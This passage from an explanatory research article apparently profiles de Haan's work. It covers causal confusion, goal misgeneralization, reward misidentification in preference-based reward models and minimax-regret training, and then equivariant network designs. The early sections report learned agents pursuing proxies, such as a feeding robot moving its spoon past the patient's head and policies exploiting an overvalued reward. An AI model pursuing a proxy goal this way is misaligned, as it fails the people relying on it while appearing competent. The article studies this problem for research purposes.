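Neither Langosco's nor Shah's paper cites de Haan. Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization "has not been the focus of any previous academic work". They trace the idea to online discussions from 2016 onward and to 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which was perhaps the first to separate failures of goals from failures of capability. De Haan's paper appeared the same year, but it came from robot learning and had a different purpose. Langosco's claim about previous work is fair if it refers to the combination of intact skills and a wrong goal, though it would be too strong as a claim about the underlying ambiguity.

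In June 2022, Robert Kirk and David Krueger (a co-author of Langosco's paper) explicitly linked causal confusion to goal misgeneralization in an online essay. They credit de Haan's paper with the term "causal confusion" but note that others had described similar problems before. They argue that a causally confused model may lose competence in new situations or, if the confusion concerns its goals, may competently pursue the wrong goal. The brake-light car and the warehouse robot illustrate the same distinction.

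De Haan does not appear to have commented publicly on AI alignment or AI risk, though he co-wrote "FoMo Rewards" (2023), which combines a vision model with a language model to produce a reward based on how well an agent's behavior matches a written instruction. That work is about how to specify a goal, but goal misgeneralization can happen even when the goal is specified correctly.

### Causal confusion in a learned reward

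Developers often have no reward function to give an agent, so they train a reward model to supply one. People compare pairs of behaviors, and the model learns to score the preferred one higher. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether such a model can itself be causally confused. For each of three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, they used that reward to generate 52,326 comparisons. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

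| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad policies above the good ones, by 277 to 124 in the feeding task, so poor policy training does not explain the gap. The policies had found behavior that the reward model overvalued. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because speed had been slightly correlated with reward in the comparisons.

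The feeding robot moved its spoon toward the back of the patient's head. Nearly all the recorded attempts had approached the mouth from the front, so moving further in that direction had usually brought the spoon closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward the direction instead of the closeness. It used the right input, since the spoon's position relative to the mouth does determine the true reward, but it computed the wrong function of it. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved performance on the reaching task but did not help with feeding. De Haan's method aims to find the right causes, which would not have been enough here.

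Hiding a true cause from the reward model hurt performance more. When the model could not observe the food, the success rate on the feeding task fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted observations succeeded 99% of the time.

Tien and colleagues cite de Haan alongside Langosco and Shah, and distinguish their own problem from goal misgeneralization, where the true reward is present throughout training. The distinction holds for the policy, which optimized the faulty reward it received. But if the reward model and the policy are counted as a single system, that system received correct feedback, since the comparisons came from the true reward. It still learned to competently pursue something else, so at least some of these cases could qualify as goal misgeneralization under Shah's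 broader definition.

Kirk and Krueger were skeptical that the results would extend to other settings. They suggested that the results in the workshop version, *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), could be explained by a hard task, limited data and no pretraining. High accuracy on held-out comparisons makes limited data a less likely explanation, but the small networks in these experiments were not pretrained, unlike the reward models that developers derive from large language models.

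### Does training on more data cure it?

Kirk and Krueger's main argument was about large models that learn by predicting a fixed dataset. Such a model minimizes its average error, so it will use any correlation that helps, and the data will lack some of the causes behind those correlations. They use the example of someone who wears shorts and buys ice cream when it is sunny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people in shorts buy ice cream on 80% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy ones. If 90% of the days people wear shorts are sunny in one town and 30% in another, the chance that someone in shorts buys ice cream is 73% in the first town and 31% in the second. A model given neither the weather nor the name of the town learns some average of the two and is wrong in both places. More data with the same mix of towns does not help. The correlation is also no guide to increasing sales, because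 handing out shorts would not make people buy more ice cream.

When people use these models to act, the actions lead to situations that the dataset does not cover. Kirk and Krueger thought this might limit how well models reason with human concepts. They considered it less likely to stop models from understanding those concepts, and least likely to stop them from becoming highly competent.

One reply is that text contains reports of experiments, repairs and mistakes as well as passive observations, so a model can learn from it what happens when someone intervenes. Another is that later training, on the model's own attempts or on human judgments, may correct whatever confusion remains. Kirk and Krueger anticipated both possibilities and regarded the effect of later training as the most important open question.

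By 2026 the replies look strong on competence. Models that began by predicting fixed data now carry out long tasks as agents, so causal confusion has not prevented them from becoming capable. This is not a clean test of the original argument, because developers now also use reinforcement learning on the models' own attempts. Even so, the argument gives little reason to expect that capable systems cannot be built.

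The replies are weaker when applied to goals. Knowing what causes what does not determine which of two goals a model will pursue, and Gopher's redundant questions are a small example of this. Reinforcement learning can distinguish an intended goal from a proxy only if training includes situations where the two call for different behavior.

### Finding the situations where goals come apart

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, again including Krueger, asked how to make training concentrate on those situations when they are rare.

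Suppose a mouse in a maze gets 1 point for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training levels and somewhere else in the remaining 1%. A policy that always goes to the corner scores at least 0.99 on average, so ordinary training can improve its average score by at most 0.01. If the cheese is almost always elsewhere after deployment, the same policy scores close to zero.

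The researchers prove a general version of this. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can lose the agent a substantial part of the true reward, and let ε be how far below the best average score a policy can be when training stops. With scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, failing completely on those levels lowers the average score by at most α. So whenever α ≤ ε, some policy that pursues the proxy in deployment counts as good enough in training. The theorem doesn't show that this outcome is likely.

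Their alternative is to minimize the worst-case regret. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected reward and the maximum runs over all policies π′. An adversary chooses the levels where regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. Against the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary picks levels with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is 1 instead of an average of 0.01. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere. Any policy within ε of that ideal is therefore within ε of the best possible score under every mixture of levels, including the one it meets in use.

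Sergey Levine, de Haan's co-author, also co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced this kind of regret-based training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two current versions in three grid worlds. Both save the levels with the highest estimated regret and replay them, and one also edits those levels to make new ones. In the maze with cheese in the corner, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels went wrong until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while the regret-based methods needed 1% or less. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough even for ordinary training. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

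In the most complex task, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the editing method did worse than ordinary training. To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best achievable score, which it estimated from the best score the agent had reached so far. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent rarely reached a high score by chance, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret. With exact regret, which the researchers could compute for these small worlds, the same method was robust in all three tasks even when the revealing levels were extremely rare.

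Both versions also need a way to reach a revealing level. If the original training levels include none, replay has none to store, although editing can still succeed if the edits can move the cheese away from the corner. The reward must also be correct in those unusual levels, which are the ones a designer is least likely to have thought about.

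## De Haan's later work on networks with built-in symmetry

After the 2019 paper, de Haan mostly turned from causality to geometry, and studied how to build known symmetries into a neural network so that it does not have to learn them. He writes on his own page, "I've dipped my toes in causality, but decided that it wasn't for me." He did a doctorate at the University of Amsterdam under Max Welling, from April 2019 to April 2023 according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. He also worked with Taco Cohen at Qualcomm's AI lab. His page lists CuspAI as his employer, where he uses simulation and machine learning to look for materials that capture carbon, but its newest entries date from 2024, so he may have moved since.

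### What equivariance means

A network f is equivariant to a set of transformations if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g in the set. Transforming the input and then applying the network gives the same result as applying the network and then transforming the output.

The rule "return the midpoint of two points" is equivariant to rotation. Given (0, 0) and (2, 0), it returns (1, 0). If both points turn by 90 degrees around the origin, to (0, 0) and (0, 2), the midpoint turns with them, to (0, 1). The rule "return the point furthest to the right" is not equivariant. Given (0, 0) and (2, 1), it returns (2, 1). The same turn moves the points to (0, 0) and (−1, 2), and the rule then returns (0, 0) instead of (−1, 2).

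An equivariant network can compute only rules that respect its built-in symmetry, which helps when the task has that symmetry. An ordinary network can also compute rules that break the symmetry, so it has to learn from examples which kind the task needs.

### Surfaces without a preferred direction

A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies one small set of weights, called a kernel, at every position. This works because "up" and "right" mean the same thing at every pixel. These directions have no fixed meaning on the surface of an artery or a human body, which computers store as a mesh of points joined by edges. A network can give all neighbors of a point the same weight regardless of direction, but then it cannot detect a pattern's orientation.

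De Haan, Weiler and colleagues (2020), in *Gauge Equivariant Mesh CNNs*, made the kernel depend on direction. At each point p, their method picks one neighbor arbitrarily as direction zero and measures the angle θ of every other neighbor q from there. The new feature at p is

f′(p) = K_self f(p) + Σ K(θ) ρ f(q),

where the sum runs over the neighbors and the network learns K_self and K. The matrix ρ is needed because an arrow stored at q is relative to q's own direction zero, and q's part of the surface may tilt away from p's. Multiplying by ρ carries the arrow over to p's frame, a step that mathematicians call parallel transport.

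The arbitrary choice of direction zero must not affect the result. If direction zero turns by an angle g, the kernel therefore has to satisfy

K(θ − g) = ρ_out(−g) K(θ) ρ_in(g),

where ρ_in and ρ_out convert the input and output features between the old frame and the new one. One solution is K(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), which turns brightness values into an arrow. Suppose only the eastern neighbor is bright, with value 1. If east is direction zero, the output is (1, 0), an arrow pointing east. If north is direction zero, east lies at −90 degrees and the output is (0, −1). The second axis now points west, so this is the same arrow. When input and output are both plain numbers, the condition forces K to be equal in all directions, so a direction-sensitive network has to pass arrows or similar objects between its layers.

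The researchers tested this on handwritten digits drawn on meshes of 28 × 28 points. The error on a flat mesh was 0.60%, compared with 19.80% for a network of the same size that ignored direction. Bending the mesh without stretching it left the error exactly the same. Crumpling it raised the error for most of the trained networks.

On a second task, matching points between scans of human bodies, the network was 99.73% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99.89% when the researchers let the last layers break the symmetry. All the body meshes had the same pattern of connections, so orientation was useful information that strict equivariance discarded.

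### Different layers for different graphs

A molecule or a social network can be represented as a graph, a set of nodes and connections. A computer has to number the nodes, but the numbering is arbitrary. Graph networks usually handle this with layers that are equivariant to every renumbering and apply one map to all graphs with the same number of nodes. In *Natural Graph Networks*, De Haan, Cohen and Welling (2020) showed that this is stricter than necessary, because a layer has to process two graphs equivalently only if they are the same apart from their numbering.

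For example, no renumbering turns three nodes in a row into a triangle, so a network may use unrelated weights for the two graphs. The network only has to give the same answer for the row, suitably renumbered, however its nodes are numbered. The row also looks the same from either end, so a layer for it must treat both ends alike. With one number per node, a linear layer for the row alone has five free weights, while a linear layer that is equivariant to all renumberings has two, one for a node's own value and one for the sum of all values.

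De Haan and his co-authors expressed this in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects and the arrows between them. Here the objects are numbered graphs, and an arrow is a renumbering φ that turns a graph G into a matching graph G′. A functor translates one category into another while preserving how arrows combine. In this case the functor ρ assigns to each graph a space of features, such as three numbers for a three-node graph, and to each renumbering the corresponding reordering of those numbers. A second functor, ρ′, does the same for the layer's output. The layer has a separate map K_G for each graph, and it is a natural transformation if

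ρ′(φ) ∘ K_G = K_G′ ∘ ρ(φ)

for every φ. Computing and then renumbering must give the same result as renumbering and then computing. Equivariance is the special case in which the category has only one object, so that K_G and K_G′ are the same map.

Processing a large graph as a whole takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also applied the condition locally, where two connections share weights only if their surroundings match. Few surroundings match in an irregular graph, so the network would have little to generalize from. The practical version therefore computes each message between nodes with a small graph network that takes the surroundings as input.

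A local network of this kind reached 98.82% accuracy on digits projected onto a 20-sided solid, compared with 96.17% for a standard graph network. Applying random symmetries of the solid did not change either figure. The practical version ranked first on one of seven standard graph classification datasets and second on four, but eleventh on a dataset of proteins.

### One format for points, planes and motions

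*Geometric Algebra Transformer* (Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the transformer, the design behind today's language models, into a single design that handles many kinds of geometric data. In a transformer, each item draws on all the others through a weighting called attention. The paper's network, GATr, stores each geometric item as a multivector, a list of 16 numbers. One component holds a plain number, four represent a plane, six a line, four a point, and the last a signed volume. GATr stores the point (x, y, z) as (x, y, z, 1) in the four point components.

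Rotations, reflections and translations fit into the same 16 components, and the network applies them by multiplication. The basic elements e₁, e₂ and e₃ each square to 1, and swapping two different ones changes the sign, so e₁e₂ = −e₂e₁. The plane through the origin with normal (3, 2, 0) is 3e₁ + 2e₂, and e₁ stands for a mirror perpendicular to the first axis. Reflecting the plane in the mirror gives

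−e₁(3e₁ + 2e₂)e₁ = −3e₁ + 2e₂,

which reverses the first coordinate of the normal, as a mirror should. A fourth element, e₀, squares to zero and makes room for translations and for planes that miss the origin.

An unrestricted linear map between two multivectors has 256 weights. Brehmer and colleagues prove that a map equivariant to rotations, reflections and translations has only nine free weights. Attention compares two items through their eight components without e₀, using a product that these motions leave unchanged. An optional extra term depends on the squared distance between two points, so nearby points can get more attention. If something breaks the symmetry, such as gravity singling out a direction, the user can supply that direction as another input.

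In the most realistic test, the networks predicted how strongly blood flow rubs against artery walls, which helps predict aneurysms. They trained on 1,600 simulated arteries with about 7,000 points each. The table shows each network's average error, including that of de Haan's earlier mesh network.

| Network | Arteries in random orientations | All arteries aligned |
|---|---|---|
| GATr | 5.6% | 5.5% |
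| Mesh network (2020) | 7.7% | 7.8% |
| Standard transformer | 10.5% | 6.0% |
| PointNet++, a non-equivariant network | 12.3% | 8.6% |

The standard transformer performed almost as well as GATr once the arteries all pointed the same way, so most of GATr's advantage came from not having to learn about orientation. Aligning the data is an easy alternative here, but Brehmer and colleagues point out that it works only for fairly straight arteries, not ones that branch and turn.

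GATr also learned robotic block stacking from 11,000 expert demonstrations. It scored 74.8 out of 100, against 69.8 for a standard transformer in the same planning system. With 1% of the demonstrations, it matched the standard transformer trained on all of them.

In another experiment, the networks learned to predict the motion of planets and were then tested on planetary systems in a distant part of space. The equivariant networks were as accurate as before, while the others failed. Equivariance thus protects a network against distributional shift in advance, but only if the designer can describe the shift as a known transformation. The shift that exposes causal confusion occurs when the imitator takes over from the expert, and it cannot be described this way.

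*Lorentz-Equivariant Geometric Algebra Transformers for High-Energy Physics* (Spinner, Bresó et al., 2024), which de Haan co-wrote, adapts the design to particle collisions. In special relativity, observers moving relative to one another measure different values for a particle's energy and momentum, and Lorentz transformations convert one observer's values into another's. The adapted network, L-GATr, is equivariant to these transformations. A collider breaks the symmetry because its beams point in a particular direction, so L-GATr receives the beam direction as an input and can learn to depart from the symmetry where necessary. It matched or beat specialized networks at estimating the quantum amplitudes of collisions, recognizing the decay products of top quarks and generating simulated collisions.

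### Can large networks learn symmetry from data?

The main objection to this line of work is that a large network can learn symmetries from data, especially with data augmentation, which randomly transforms the training examples. Prominent recent models of protein folding and molecular shape don't use equivariance. The four designers of GATr tested the objection in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025).

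The researchers simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. Given a scene at two successive moments, the networks had to predict where every corner of every object would be at the next. They trained GATr and a standard transformer in many sizes, with budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations.

At each budget, GATr's loss was about half the standard transformer's. The best achievable losses for a budget C fitted the curves

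L = 1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer, and

L = 0.14 / C^0.236 for GATr.

By the first curve, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. But the researchers counted theoretical operations, and their implementation of GATr used the hardware less efficiently than the transformer did. They report that two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time, which could cancel most of the advantage. The curves are also weak evidence about training with much more computation. If extended, they would meet near 10^27 operations, but the exponents are uncertain enough that the gap might never close, or might even grow.

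The data experiment supports the objection more clearly. With few distinct examples, GATr did far better than a standard transformer trained without augmentation. Augmentation closed this gap when the standard transformer was trained on the same data thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference, and GATr kept its lead. Brehmer and colleagues caution that they studied only one task and two types of network, and that the largest language models of the time used about a million times more computation.

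Newer evidence comes mostly from interatomic potentials, networks that replace slow quantum calculations by predicting the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained several types on up to 34 million molecular structures. Error fell faster with computation for designs that could represent more symmetry, so the gap between designs grew with scale. This was also true when they measured actual training time, which addresses the main weakness of the 2024 study. However, they left out standard transformers, which became unstable when scaled up on this task.

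Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also found that penalizing a network for breaking the symmetry did not bring the same benefits as building it in. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) reports a more favorable result for teaching symmetry through training. It adds an objective that aligns a standard transformer's internal features for rotated copies of a molecule, and this scaled better than ordinary augmentation. That comparison does not show whether it scales as well as built-in symmetry.

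How much a network has to learn depends on the symmetry. *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) estimates how many orientations a network would have to be trained on to learn rotational symmetry. If atoms up to 4 ångströms away matter and positions need a resolution of 0.1 ångström, the number is 4π × 4² / 0.1², or about 20,000, which is feasible with a large dataset. Learning mirror symmetry through a point takes only one extra copy of each structure. Learning that the order of the atoms is irrelevant would take an infeasible number of copies, and nearly all current models build that symmetry in. The "standard" transformer in the 2024 study does too, so both models compared there had some built-in symmetry.

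Networks learn rotations from data only approximately. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, found that augmentation can make the approximation very accurate, but that adding a minimum of built-in structure further improved stability and accuracy. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which potentials with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 for equivariance and unconstrained ones scored close to zero. It recommends more training on rotated copies as a remedy that takes few resources. A model with a low score has measurably imperfect symmetry but may still predict energies well.

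### The remaining link to causality

According to his ELLIS profile, de Haan's doctorate aimed to build the mathematics of both symmetry and causality into neural networks. After the work on graphs, he planned to study causality with category theory and to explore how equivariance arises in causal models. On his university page, he also describes "building bridges between geometric deep learning and causality". No title on his publication list indicates a general theory combining the two. The symmetry work is not alignment research, although *Natural Graph Networks* ends with the hope that a better mathematical language may make machine learning systems safer.

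Apart from the paper on deconfounding imitation learning, his work closest to his old subject was *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022). The 2019 method could test which inputs were causes only if the inputs were already separate variables, and a camera image is not divided up that way. The underlying variables cannot be recovered from images alone without further assumptions. Brehmer, de Haan and their co-authors asked whether they can be recovered from pairs of images taken before and after a random intervention, without labels for which variable the intervention changed.

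They proved that it does, under strict conditions. Each intervention must change at most one variable and cut it off from its usual causes, every variable must sometimes be the target, and all variables must be continuous. All other random influences must stay the same within a pair. Under these conditions, two causal models that produce the same distribution of image pairs have the same variables and causal graph, up to renaming the variables and rescaling each one separately.

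The proof uses the fact that intervening on a variable gives it a new value that is independent of everything before. If a model had mixed two variables, such as a robot arm's position and a lamp's brightness, then after an intervention on the arm, the mixture's new value would still depend on the lamp's old brightness. The proof also relies on a condition much like the one for graphs. Translating from one model to the other and then intervening must give the same result as intervening and then translating.

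In simulated images of a robot arm touching connected lights, the method separated the variables almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 out of 1, and recovered the correct causal graph. A similar method that assumed independent variables scored 0.34 and got five connections wrong. The new method worked reliably with up to about ten variables, but it had difficulty when the lights could only be on or off, like the brake light in the 2019 paper. Brehmer and colleagues call the setting "far from practical".
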